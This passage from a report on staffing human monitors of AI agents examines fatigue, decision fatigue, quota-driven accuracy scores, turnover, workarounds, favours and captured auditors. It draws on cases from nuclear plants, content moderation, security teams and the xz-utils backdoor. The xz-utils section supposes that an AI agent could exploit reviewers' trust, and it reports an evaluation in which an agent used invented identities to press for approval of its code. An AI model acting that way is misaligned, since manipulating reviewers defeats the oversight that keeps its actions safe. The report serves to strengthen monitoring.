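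Frequent breaks should get more weight at night than they did for daytime screeners. Folkard and Tucker note that a long night shift with many breaks might be safer than a shorter one with few. The meta-analysis found the highest risks when people went more than four hours without a break, had breaks of under 30 minutes, or worked more than three nights in a row.

### Work-hour limits and the sleeping controller

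Nuclear power has some of the most detailed rules on fatigue. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits control-room operators and certain other staff to 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, and 72 hours in any seven days. They must normally have ten hours off between shifts and a break of at least 34 hours in any nine days. Plants must also give them a minimum number of days off or limit their average hours to 54 a week.

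An AI company could adopt these limits quickly, and they would expose some bad arrangements. For example, the on-call responder described earlier gets eleven pages in a night. If the company counted that night as work, the responder could not come in the next morning, because they would not have had a ten-hour break.

But the limits mainly control how long people work. They permit 12-hour night shifts, although injuries rise after the ninth hour, and a plant could schedule someone for six of these shifts in a week and still meet its averages. The limits would also have allowed the rota behind a well-known failure.

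Shortly after midnight on 23 March 2011, two airliners approached Reagan National Airport and nobody in the tower answered their calls. Controllers at a regional centre couldn't reach the tower either. They kept in touch with the pilots, and both aircraft landed safely. The only controller on duty, a supervisor with 20 years' experience, told NTSB investigators that he had fallen asleep. He was on his fourth consecutive overnight shift, from 10pm to 6am. That comes to 32 hours of work in four days, with 16 hours off between shifts, which is well within the nuclear limits.

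The US government responded by putting a second controller on the overnight shift. For a monitoring company, this would double the cost of the night seat, and the main benefit would be that someone would notice if a reviewer fell asleep. A sleeping controller became obvious as soon as an aircraft called, but a sleeping reviewer might go unnoticed for hours on a quiet night because an empty queue needs no response. Software could ask the reviewer to press a key every 15 minutes or so and page a colleague if they didn't. The key press would only prove that the reviewer was awake, but the tower's problem was a sleeping controller.

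### The last inspection of the day

Some changes in performance over a working day have more to do with wanting to go home. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, by Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel, examines food-safety inspections in the United States. Inspectors cited fewer violations the longer they had already spent inspecting that day, and fewer when an inspection was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time.

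The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* gives effect sizes from an earlier version of the research. Citations fell by 3.2% with each successive inspection in a day, and by 5.1% when the inspection risked prolonging the shift. At 3.2% per inspection, the fourth restaurant of the day would receive about 9% fewer citations than if the inspector had visited it first. These effects are modest. Ibanez and Toffel's *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* reports an average of 2.42 violations per inspection, so a 5.1% reduction means that inspectors cite one fewer violation in about every eight inspections.

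Ibanez and Toffel also found that inspectors were tougher after visiting a place with many violations. This resembles the prevalence effect, since people who have just found problems look harder for the next one. Ibanez and Toffel estimated that inspectors could find 11% more violations if this effect were doubled and both timing effects were removed.

The data have the strength of covering 12,017 real inspections, but they include only the violations that inspectors wrote down. Nobody knows how many violations there were to find, so we can't calculate d′ or tell whether inspectors noticed fewer violations late in the day or left more of them unrecorded. The effect of running late hints at the second explanation, because inspectors don't suddenly become worse at seeing violations when an inspection might last past five o'clock.

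This probably applies to AI monitoring with little change. A reviewer who opens a serious alert ten minutes before the end of a shift faces an hour of phone calls if the alert is real, but can leave on time if it is harmless. More rest would not remove that incentive to call it harmless. The company could let reviewers pass late alerts to the next shift without giving a reason, and pay them for the extra time when a case can't wait.

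### The dispute over decision fatigue

According to a popular theory called decision fatigue, making decisions is itself tiring, so people fall back on easy or safe choices after a long series of them. If it is right, it matters a great deal for reviewers, who spend most of the day making decisions.

In the most famous study, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined more than 1,000 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to its starting level after a food break. The researchers suggested that tired judges fell back on refusal, which leaves the prisoner where he is.

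Critics doubted that the cases came in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) found that prisoners without a lawyer, who rarely get parole, tended to come last before a break. Glöckner (2016) showed with simulations that, if favourable rulings take longer, a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break would produce some of the same pattern. These objections make it very hard to believe that a meal break raised the rate of favourable rulings by 65 percentage points, though they don't prove that the judges were unaffected.

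Similar patterns have appeared in medicine. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites research in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on, and more opioids for back pain towards the end of the day. The same difficulty arises here, because patients seen late in the day may differ from those seen earlier.

In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested for decision fatigue in 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data. They predicted that tired nurses would choose their own most common rating more often, and would give higher ratings on average to be safe.

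The best comparison used the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Morning-shift nurses had by then worked for six and a half hours on average, and afternoon-shift nurses for little more than half an hour. Both groups took calls from the same queue in nearly random order. A second comparison used busy runs of calls just before and after a break.

Neither comparison supported either prediction. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. The researchers had found a pattern that resembled decision fatigue when they looked at time of day in an earlier batch of calls. They distrusted it because the mix of callers also changes through the day, and a similar change in cases may explain the results of some older studies.

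Andersson and colleagues do not rule out a weaker effect, or one that appears only in certain settings. The nurses had a lunch break and one or two shorter breaks, and the main tests left out night shifts. The researchers also measured how nurses rated the calls but did not check whether the ratings were correct, so a tired nurse could keep the same average rating while giving some of the high ratings to the wrong people.

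Even so, this is the closest of these tasks to reading alerts about AI agents. The nurses handled about 21 calls in a shift, compared with the 30 or so alerts suggested earlier, and had to decide from incomplete information how quickly someone else should act. The main difference is that urgent calls are routine for nurses, while reviewers rarely see a real alert and may learn to discount every alert, whether or not they are tired.

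A monitoring team whose shifts overlap can check for decision fatigue with little extra work. It could assign alerts at random to people who are finishing and people who have just started, and compare how often each group escalates. If the rates are the same, shorter shifts are unlikely to increase escalations.

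## Quotas, accuracy scores and turnover in content moderation

Content moderators decide whether social media posts break a platform's rules. Users or software flag the posts first, so the job resembles reading alerts about AI agents, although moderators decide much faster. Facebook had about 15,000 moderators by early 2019, many working for outside contractors. Their employers measure speed and accuracy closely, so moderation is good evidence of what happens when a company manages reviewers by targets.

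### A moderator's day in Phoenix

For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that ran a moderation site for Facebook in Phoenix, Arizona. One of them, whom Newton calls Miguel, worked through a queue of posts in no particular order, so a racist joke might come just before a video of a murder. He spent less than 30 seconds on each item and judged up to 400 a day, for about $15 an hour. He had two 15-minute breaks, half an hour for lunch and nine minutes of "wellness time" to recover from distressing posts.

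Phoenix's pace was not unusual. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) summarises research showing that moderators typically take about 10 to 30 seconds per decision. Miguel had no formal quota, but managers asked for an explanation when his daily total fell into the 200s. Facebook said it told contractors not to press moderators to meet quotas. Moderators quoted in HeraldNet's *Inside Facebook, moderators are waging a quiet battle* said that having their accuracy constantly measured put as much pressure on them as a quota would.

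Miguel had to decide whether a post broke the rules and then pick the rule it broke. Correctly removing a post but giving the wrong reason counted as an error. Facebook usually issued official changes to the rules every other Wednesday and smaller clarifications almost daily, on an internal feed that did not show them in date order. Six people told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction was at the top of the feed. Miguel could ask a more experienced colleague for help, but at 30 seconds an item, a ten-minute conversation took as long as 20 decisions.

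He made about 1,500 decisions a week, and Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random to audit. Another Cognizant employee, called a QA (for quality assurance), reviewed these decisions, and Facebook's own staff then checked some of the QA's work. The accuracy score was essentially the share of audited decisions on which the auditors agreed with the moderator. Facebook's target was 95%, and the Phoenix site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. Creative Loafing Tampa reported that Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, had a target of 98% in 2019 and regularly missed it.

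### What the score rewards

Miguel told Newton that "accuracy is only judged by agreement". If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision counted as correct.

A moderator who wants a high score should therefore predict what the auditor will say. For example, a moderator who knows the local slang might be almost sure that a post contains a real threat, but expect only 30% of auditors to recognise it. Leaving the post up then has a 70% chance of matching the auditor's decision, compared with 30% for removing it. Predicting the auditor and judging the post usually lead to the same answer, because auditors are usually right. The answers differ when the moderator knows something the auditor does not, which is when a human reviewer is most useful.

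Chance also has a large effect on a score based on so few decisions. With 55 audited items, each error lowers the score by 1.8 percentage points, and a third error takes it below 95%. If managers calculate the score weekly, a moderator who agrees with the auditors 97% of the time in the long run will still miss the target in about 23% of weeks, and one whose long-run rate is exactly 95% will miss it in about 52%.

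Moderators risked losing their jobs if their accuracy score fell below 95%, so they had good reason to contest every error. They called a successful appeal "getting the point back". A moderator with three errors among 55 items scored 94.5%, and one successful appeal raised that to 96.4%.

Cognizant did not allow moderators to lobby QAs directly, but two former QAs told Newton that moderators did so regularly. One of them, Randy, sometimes found moderators waiting by his car after work. Five or six times in a year, someone tried to intimidate him into changing a decision, and he began to carry a concealed gun to work. Cognizant said that it would investigate the safety problems and that bringing a gun to work broke its rules.

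Appeals can inflate accuracy scores even when everyone behaves well. Moderators appeal when a QA reviewer wrongly marks them down, but they have no reason to appeal when a reviewer wrongly approves a bad decision, so the process corrects only the mistakes that lower the score. A 2020 report from NYU Stern, New York University's business school, found that disputes with quality-control staff took up time and attention and contributed to a rancorous atmosphere.

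An AI company would have the same problem if it graded its reviewers against a senior colleague's opinion. Reviewers who noticed that this colleague always dismissed odd file copies would learn to dismiss them too. The company could instead investigate a few cases fully each week, by asking the employee who started the agent what the task was and tracing everything the agent did next. This would take hours per case, but it would let the company grade reviewers on what had happened.

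### How a 98% score can hide the worst misses

Even if auditors make no mistakes, an overall accuracy score is a poor measure of how well a moderator handles rare cases. Suppose 15 of a moderator's 1,500 weekly items are serious, such as credible threats of violence, and the other 1,485 are routine. The table compares three imaginary moderators.

| Moderator | Routine items correct | Serious items correct | Accuracy | Meets a 98% target? |
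|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at routine items | 1,470 of 1,485 | 3 of 15 | 98.2% | Yes |
| Misses every serious item | 1,470 of 1,485 | 0 of 15 | 98.0% | Yes |
| Good at serious items | 1,440 of 1,485 | 15 of 15 | 97.0% | No |

The moderator who catches every serious item is the only one who misses the target. If b is the share of items that are serious, h the share of those that the moderator gets right, and s the share of routine items that the moderator gets right, then

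accuracy = b × h + (1 − b) × s.

If 1% of cases are serious, a moderator who misses all of them scores only one percentage point lower on accuracy than one who catches them all. Choosing the wrong reason for 15 rude jokes can lower the score by as much.

A manager who reads the audits closely might not notice either. The first moderator in the table misses 12 serious items a week, but in about 64% of weeks a random audit of 55 items would include none of them. To estimate a hit rate of around 80% to within ten percentage points, the auditors would need about 61 serious items. At a base rate of 1%, they would have to audit about 6,100 random items to find that many. This would take over two years at 55 items a week, and most of the former moderators Newton spoke to had quit after about a year.

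A company can get an answer sooner by auditing serious and routine items separately. For example, it could draw 30 of the 55 weekly items from those that software or users had marked as severe, and report that result separately. This would stop routine work from hiding poor results on severe items, though it would not reveal serious cases that had gone unmarked.

### Conditions since 2019

Recent reports suggest that the pressure has continued, often in countries with lower wages. Meta, Facebook's parent company, used the contractor Sama in Kenya until the work there led to lawsuits. In April 2025, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2025) reported that Meta had secretly moved the work to a site in Ghana run by the outsourcer Teleperformance. Workers there complained of low pay, punishing targets and surveillance.

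The Kenyan dispute has also grown. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports on a lawsuit for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings in which one worker accuses Meta and Sama of intimidating staff and dismissing those who did not comply. More than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for their conditions, according to *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa). *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) describes how responsibility for the moderators' mental health was still unresolved in November 2026. These are mostly allegations from people in conflict with their employers, so they are better evidence of what workers object to than of how common each practice is.

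Some platforms now want fewer moderators. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that dismissed workers are fighting the decision. If software takes over the easy posts, the remaining moderators will probably see a larger share of ambiguous ones, and an accuracy target set for the old mix will be harder to meet.

### Psychological harm and time in the job

Spence and DeMarco surveyed moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. Of about 200 moderators there, 160 (80%) answered. The survey included CORE-10, ten questions about distress over the past week, scored out of 40. The moderators averaged 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a separate study of the general population, and 24.4% had moderate to severe distress. In an earlier anonymous online survey of moderators elsewhere, the figure was 34.6%. That survey may have attracted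 people with bad experiences, so the lower figure is probably more reliable, at least for this company.

The 29% who saw upsetting material daily scored about 4.5 points higher for distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly. But the survey was done only once, so it can't establish that the job caused the distress. It also missed anyone who had already left because of distress. The company does not allow the researchers to share the data.

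*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder, which shows that the harm can be severe but not how common it is. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators for 18 months, but they were using a psychological health programme at the time, so the results may not apply to moderators without one.

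The more pressing question for AI control is whether distressed reviewers miss more, but Spence and DeMarco did not measure accuracy. Moderators told TBIJ (2025) that they became numb to disturbing images after the initial horror. Numbness might help someone get through a shift or make a serious case seem ordinary.

Moderators in the survey had been in the role for 20.7 months on average. Only 24% had been in it for more than two years, and 46% had at most a year's practice at making these decisions. These figures give some idea of how long people stay, but they are not a turnover rate, because a growing company also has many new staff.

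### Burnout in security teams

Many security analysts burn out too, although they rarely have to look at violent images. In *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015), Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues reported on six months of fieldwork in a corporate security operations centre (SOC). They traced burnout to several vicious cycles in how the SOC managed its analysts, and found that the same model fitted a university SOC.

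Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues (2017), in *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too*, describe the main cycle. Managers do not trust inexperienced analysts with access to sensitive systems. Without that access, analysts can only follow the written procedure, so they learn little and managers see no reason to trust them with more. Eventually the analysts feel they are achieving nothing, and the repetition exhausts them.

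Targets make this worse. A SOC has to justify its budget, and closed tickets are easier to count than the attacks it prevented. The article describes a composite analyst, "Adam", who closes easy alerts and escalates anything that needs real investigation, because his managers count how many he closes in a day. Reviewers of AI agents would have the same incentive if their company ranked them by alerts closed. Dismissing a puzzling log or passing it on would look more productive than spending two hours on it.

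Students trained by an anthropologist did this fieldwork by working as analysts at five SOCs over four years. They saw much that people would not mention in an interview, including how boring the work was. One of them burned out within weeks. But five workplaces are a small sample, and this kind of fieldwork can't measure how many more attacks a burnt-out analyst misses.

The researchers tried to remedy this at one SOC, where an analyst was spending about ten minutes on each malware alert just to find out whose computer it concerned and where it was. They built software that did this in ten seconds, which left more time for interesting work. The manager then asked a compliance analyst to handle malware alerts too. The compliance analyst lacked the expertise and found the tool hard to use, so the researchers had to redesign it for him. Saving reviewers' time doesn't help if managers immediately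 fill it with work that people can't do well.

### How departures reduce skill

When a reviewer leaves, the others have to cover the work until a replacement is ready. The SANS Institute cites a survey in which filling a post in a security operations center (SOC) took seven months on average. Training adds to the delay. *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers*, by Sundaramurthy, Case and colleagues, describes a SOC where new analysts spent at least two months studying and shadowing colleagues before they could take a shift.

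These figures make it possible to estimate what turnover does to a team of 15. If people stay for T months, including two in training, and each vacancy lasts seven months, then

share of posts with a trained person = (T − 2) / (T + 7).

| Average stay | Trained people at work | Of these, with over a year in the job | Extra load on each trained person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 12.5 | 9.8 | 20% |
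| Two years | 10.6 | 5.8 | 41% |
| One year | 7.9 | 0 | 90% |

The calculation assumes that everyone stays for exactly the average time, so a real team with a one-year average would still have a few veterans. Even so, the table shows how a team can get into trouble gradually. With a four-year average stay, each trained reviewer has 20% more work than the company planned. If the extra work drives people out after two years, the excess over the plan rises to 41% for those who remain, which gives them another reason to leave. They must also train the newcomers, usually when they have the least time.

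When people leave, a team loses their knowledge as well as their hours. In one case from the field notes, an analyst found that a web server was offering visitors a malicious file. The operations manager asked for a search of the other machines in that part of the network, because attackers had compromised similar groups of machines together before. The search found several more machines with suspicious traffic. A team of newcomers could have followed the written procedure correctly and stopped at the first server. In AI monitoring, the equivalent might be knowing that one department's agents always copy files on Fridays, so a copy on a Tuesday is strange.

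Promotion, like resignation, can remove experienced analysts from monitoring. The SOC in that case tried to keep analysts motivated by letting those who performed well apply to its engineering or incident-management teams after two years. This probably helps the company keep good people, but it also takes them away from the alerts once they have become good at reading them. Promoted analysts could perhaps spend one shift a week on their old job, which would also give newcomers somebody to ask.

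### What would be different for AI monitors

Reviewers of AI agents will mostly read commands and code, so they should see far fewer disturbing images than moderators do. Exceptions include people who test whether a model will produce violent or sexual material, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* draws on research about moderators to consider how employers can protect these testers. For other reviewers, the experience of SOC analysts is a better guide than that of the moderators in Phoenix. They are more likely to burn out from boredom or a lack of authority, and counselling would do little about either.

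The material is also more technical. Cognizant trained moderators in about four weeks, but learning to read an agent's logs could easily take six months. In the example above, with an average stay of two years, lengthening training from two months to six would cut the number of trained people from 10.6 to 8.7. A company can reduce this loss by hiring experienced engineers, though they may soon tire of a job that consists mainly of dismissing alerts.

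Each departure matters more in a smaller team. One resignation among the 1,000 moderators at Phoenix removed 0.1% of the staff, whereas one in a team of 15 removes 7%, and possibly the only person who understands a particular system. Accuracy scores also become even less informative. A reviewer who handles 30 alerts per shift reads about 120 a week, and if 0.9% of them are real problems, that is only about one a week, too few for a weekly score to show whether the reviewer is good at recognising serious cases. Auditors in a small team will also know the people whose work they mark. They are unlikely to face threats in a car park, but they may find it harder to refuse a friendly request to reconsider.

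Better pay should persuade people to stay longer. Moderators in Phoenix earned $28,800 a year while the median Facebook employee received $240,000, so it is not surprising that many left. But higher pay would not make monitoring AI agents less dull, and engineers who can do it can also find other well-paid work.

AI reviewers may not all be well paid, either. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union, lists low wages, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among the working conditions of Americans who do data work for AI companies. An AI company would save money by using a similar workforce for its first line of monitoring, but turnover would probably be as high as at a content moderation site, and the job takes much longer to learn.

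## Workarounds and favours among monitors and the people they watch

Monitors do not always follow their employers' procedures. A workaround is an unofficial way of getting the job done that skips or alters a required step. An informal favour is an unrecorded concession to someone else, usually with some expectation of return. An analyst who mutes a noisy alert to get through the queue is using a workaround, but muting it because a friend on another team is tired of answering questions about it is a favour. Better software would probably remove the reason for the workaround, but would do little to prevent the favour.

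Evidence on workarounds and favours is thin, partly because people rarely admit to them. Sundaramurthy and colleagues point out, for instance, that security analysts limit what they tell an interviewer they don't trust. Alter notes in *Theory of Workarounds* that writers on organisations and technology often mention workarounds but have seldom studied them properly. The best measurements come from auditing, where a researcher can later check what the auditor should have found.

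### Muted rules, bulk closures and shared logins

In the earlier example, a million agent sessions produced 1,009 alerts, of which nine were real. Suppose one badly written rule produced 600 of the false alerts and one of the real ones. At ten minutes each, those 601 alerts take about 100 hours to read. A reviewer who mutes the rule saves that time but misses one of the nine real alerts.

Muting the rule may be reasonable. A rushed team that recognises 70% of the real alerts it reads will catch 6.3 of the nine. If muting the rule gives the team enough time to recognise 80% of the other eight, it will catch 6.4. Muting is a much worse choice if no other rule could detect some very dangerous behaviour, or if an AI agent can find out that the rule is off.

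Closing the same 601 alerts in bulk saves as much time but falsifies the record. The log shows that a person reviewed every alert and found it harmless, so nobody knows that the rule needs repair. If developers use reviewers' decisions to improve the automated monitor, they will also train it to treat the one real alert as harmless.

People may share logins to get round limits on access. Adam, the composite analyst described earlier, was told he had no access whenever he needed to check something. A colleague's password would have let him check within a minute, but the log would have recorded his actions under the colleague's name. Anyone who found the password in a chat message, including an AI agent, would also have had that colleague's access.

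Much of the pressure to improvise comes from how managers run a SOC. In *Turning Contradictions into Innovations*, Sundaramurthy, McHugh and colleagues concluded from fieldwork that SOCs have conflicting objectives and that new tools succeeded only when they resolved those conflicts. A later article by Sundaramurthy and colleagues describes analysts as torn between doing what is right and doing what is required. An analyst called Adam sends an infected computer to be reinstalled because the procedure says so, and feels guilty about not pursuing a better remedy. When he complains that a search tool has failed again, his manager tells him to document it. Managers had often chosen tools to satisfy compliance requirements, whether or not the tools were effective.

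### Why enforcers need goodwill

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner described tolerated rule-breaking in *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), a study of an American gypsum mine and factory. Supervisors overlooked small infractions, and workers cooperated in return. When a new manager began enforcing the rules, workers felt he had broken an unwritten bargain. Both sides also ignored a no-smoking rule, except when an outside inspector was due.

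In a 1960 article, *The Norm of Reciprocity*, Gouldner argued that almost every society expects people to help, and not injure, those who have helped them. The duty not to injure is especially awkward for a monitor, because stopping a colleague's work after accepting their help can seem like a betrayal, whereas refusing them a favour is only a little rude.

Gresham Sykes found a similar bargain in a maximum-security prison in New Jersey, which he described in *The Society of Captives* (1958). Guards had less power over prisoners than they appeared to have, because they were heavily outnumbered, could not use force all day, and had few punishments left for people who had already lost almost everything. Their superiors judged them by how smoothly their part of the prison ran, which depended on the prisoners' cooperation. Guards therefore overlooked minor infractions in return for order on things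 that mattered more. If a guard later tried to become strict, prisoners could threaten to reveal what he had already overlooked.

A security analyst has even less power than a guard, and needs other employees to explain what they were doing. Suppose an analyst spends five hours of a shift on 30 alerts, at ten minutes each, and ten of them require an explanation from a colleague. If colleagues resent the analyst and their slow or grudging answers add 15 minutes to each of those ten, the work takes seven and a half hours, but an eight-hour shift with an hour of breaks leaves only seven. An organisation therefore can't expect analysts to do the job without their colleagues' goodwill.

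Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how people can come to accept a danger without any exchange of favours. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on flights before Challenger broke apart in 1986. They analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights continued. Each safe return made the next case of damage seem more ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and stressed that the people involved were mostly following their organisation's procedures.

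A favour can become normal in the same way. If 0.9% of alerts are real, a team that dismisses 50 of them on a colleague's word has a 64% chance (0.991⁵⁰) of letting nothing harmful through. After 50 harmless cases, the team will probably treat the colleague's word as good evidence. A newcomer will then learn this as normal practice and may never know it began as a favour.

Favours differ in who gains from them:

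| Who gains | Example | What the monitor may get in return |
|---|---|---|
| A fellow monitor | Keeping quiet while a colleague sleeps | The same silence on another night |
| The team under watch | Closing an alert after a brief reassurance | Quick answers to later questions |
| An outsider who has earned trust | Letting a helpful volunteer approve changes | Relief from work |

### Sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom

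In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the plant to shut down. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), operators and shift supervisors had periodically slept or been inattentive for at least five months, particularly on the 11pm to 7am shift. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, added that operators had at times left the control room area unattended, played video games and read material unrelated to the job.

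Night work helps explain why the operators were sleepy, but not why the sleeping went on for so long. Anyone awake in the control room could presumably see who was asleep. Some of the supervisors slept too, so they were in no position to object. The NRC said that managers up to and above the shift superintendent either knew and condoned this or should have known, but it did not say which of them knew. It described no explicit deal among the operators, who did not need one as long as each of them said nothing.

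Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reports that the NRC also planned to fine 33 present or former operators between $500 and $1,000 each. It had never fined individual operators before. The plant stayed closed for two years. By early 1989 the company had replaced managers from shift level up to the chief executive, and about half the replacements came from outside. It had also stopped promoting by seniority. Managers from elsewhere presumably had fewer old favours to return, though they knew less about the plant.

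Twenty years later the same plant had a similar problem with its security guards. *Whistleblower Demands NRC Commission Conducts Investigation of Security Violations*, a statement from the advocacy group POGO, says that a guard, Kerry Beal, told his supervisor in February 2007 that colleagues were sleeping. His supervisors told him not to talk about it and to be a team player.

In March, a former security manager for Wackenhut, the company that supplied the guards, wrote to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008), the letter alleged that guards were sleeping because of excessive overtime and 12-hour shifts, and feared retaliation if they complained. It also alleged that managers at Exelon, which operated the plant, knew about the sleeping and had not dealt with it properly. The NRC passed these concerns to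 Exelon without naming the writer, and Exelon replied that it could not substantiate them. NRC inspectors visited in April and May but did not adjust their inspection in response to the letter, and they found no inattentive guards.

In September a television reporter showed the NRC video of inattentive guards in the "ready room", where they could eat, read or relax between duties but had to be ready to respond. Beal had filmed ten of them asleep, according to POGO. Stockton said in *Peter Stockton's Comments to NRC's Regulatory Information Conference Seminar* that the room's door was locked and a filing cabinet stood in front of its inside window. The locked door and the cabinet suggest some planning, but they don't prove that the guards agreed to take turns. Fox News' *Sleeping Guards Lead to 65G Fine for Nuclear Plant Operator* reports that the NRC called several guards "deliberately inattentive".

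Stockton considered the episode more a problem of management than of fatigue, but the letter's complaint about overtime suggests that it was both. Tired guards had a reason to sleep, but the sleeping continued because guards hid it from the plant's managers and Beal's supervisors discouraged him from speaking. In December 2007 the NRC found that the plant's behaviour observation programme, in which staff watch for signs that a colleague is unfit for duty, had been ineffective. Staff in such programmes have to report colleagues they depend on, so it is not surprising that the programmes sometimes fail.

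Two official reviews differed on how the NRC had handled the warning. Its own review team found that staff had followed the process for two of the three concerns but should have examined Exelon's answer to the third more thoroughly. The team doubted that doing so would have changed the result. According to POGO, the NRC's inspector general found that staff had broken agency guidelines by referring a complaint about the plant's managers to the plant's operator. The inspector general seems to have had the better argument, since Exelon was in effect investigating whether its own managers had ignored the problem. An AI company should likewise not send a complaint about pressure from a research manager to that manager for an answer.

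### The helpful newcomer to xz-utils

Someone can also earn a monitor's trust to abuse it. The best-known recent case concerns xz-utils, a set of free data-compression tools that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts, which probably belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan gradually gained authority to approve changes and publish new versions.

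In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker take control of some computers remotely. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it the following month after noticing that remote logins on his machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. The backdoor had not yet reached most widely used systems.

Collin did nothing corrupt. He could not keep up with the work and reasonably handed some of it to someone who had given him real help for a long time. More paid maintainers would probably have made him harder to exploit, but they would not have solved the whole problem, because maintainers normally judge newcomers by their previous work, and Jia Tan's had mostly been good.

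An AI agent could exploit this habit with much less effort. A human attacker has to build a reputation through years of honest work, while an agent may do thousands of hours of useful work as part of its normal job. Reviewers who have found an agent reliable may start to read alerts about it less carefully. The AI agent in AISI's evaluation used invented identities to press for approval of its code, as Jia Tan's apparent helpers had done, but this maintainer refused.

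### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Few researchers have been able to compare what a monitor reported with the actual conditions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did so in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Factories chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

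The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers left about half of them under the usual system and randomly assigned the rest to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice.
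- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also checked readings at some factories under the usual system, where auditors did not expect a check. For airborne dust and soot, these auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the independent engineers found 59%. The auditors put 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. A reading slightly under the limit protected the factory and looked less suspicious than a very low one.

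Across all pollutants, the published averages imply the following:

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, by independent check | 44% | 39% |
| Readings above the limit, as auditors reported them | 16% | 33% |
| Violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

The last row is based on the assumption that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation. It is equivalent to a monitor's hit rate, and few changes to a monitoring system are likely to raise that rate so much. Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones improved most.

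Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found higher pollution readings under the new one, in which the factory no longer chose and paid the auditor. The improvement therefore can't come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforced each other. Without random checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If factories still chose their auditors, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checks. Gujarat already limited auditors to three consecutive years with the same factory and could revoke their certification. These safeguards had not prevented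 false reports, probably because auditors still needed the next customer and officials rarely used the reports.

### What familiarity does to an inspection

Auditors can have non-financial as well as financial ties to the people they inspect. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 inspections of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Auditors from one large company had looked for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits, usually on behalf of brands that bought the factories' goods.

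Inspectors found an average of 6.5 violations per inspection. They found 4% fewer (about 0.3) when someone on the team had inspected the factory before, and 8% fewer (about 0.6) when the factory or its agent paid for the inspection instead of the buyer. Better-trained teams reported more violations, as did teams whose longest-serving member had more experience, though each extra year added less.

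Returning auditors might have found less because factories tend to improve between inspections, so Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself and adjusted for how many inspections it had already had. The auditing company said it assigned staff mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that it sent familiar auditors to easier factories. But nobody measured the true number of violations, so we can't calculate a hit rate. The study also could not show why familiarity mattered. Returning auditors may have become friendly with the managers, and they may also have rechecked the problems they noticed last time and missed new ones.

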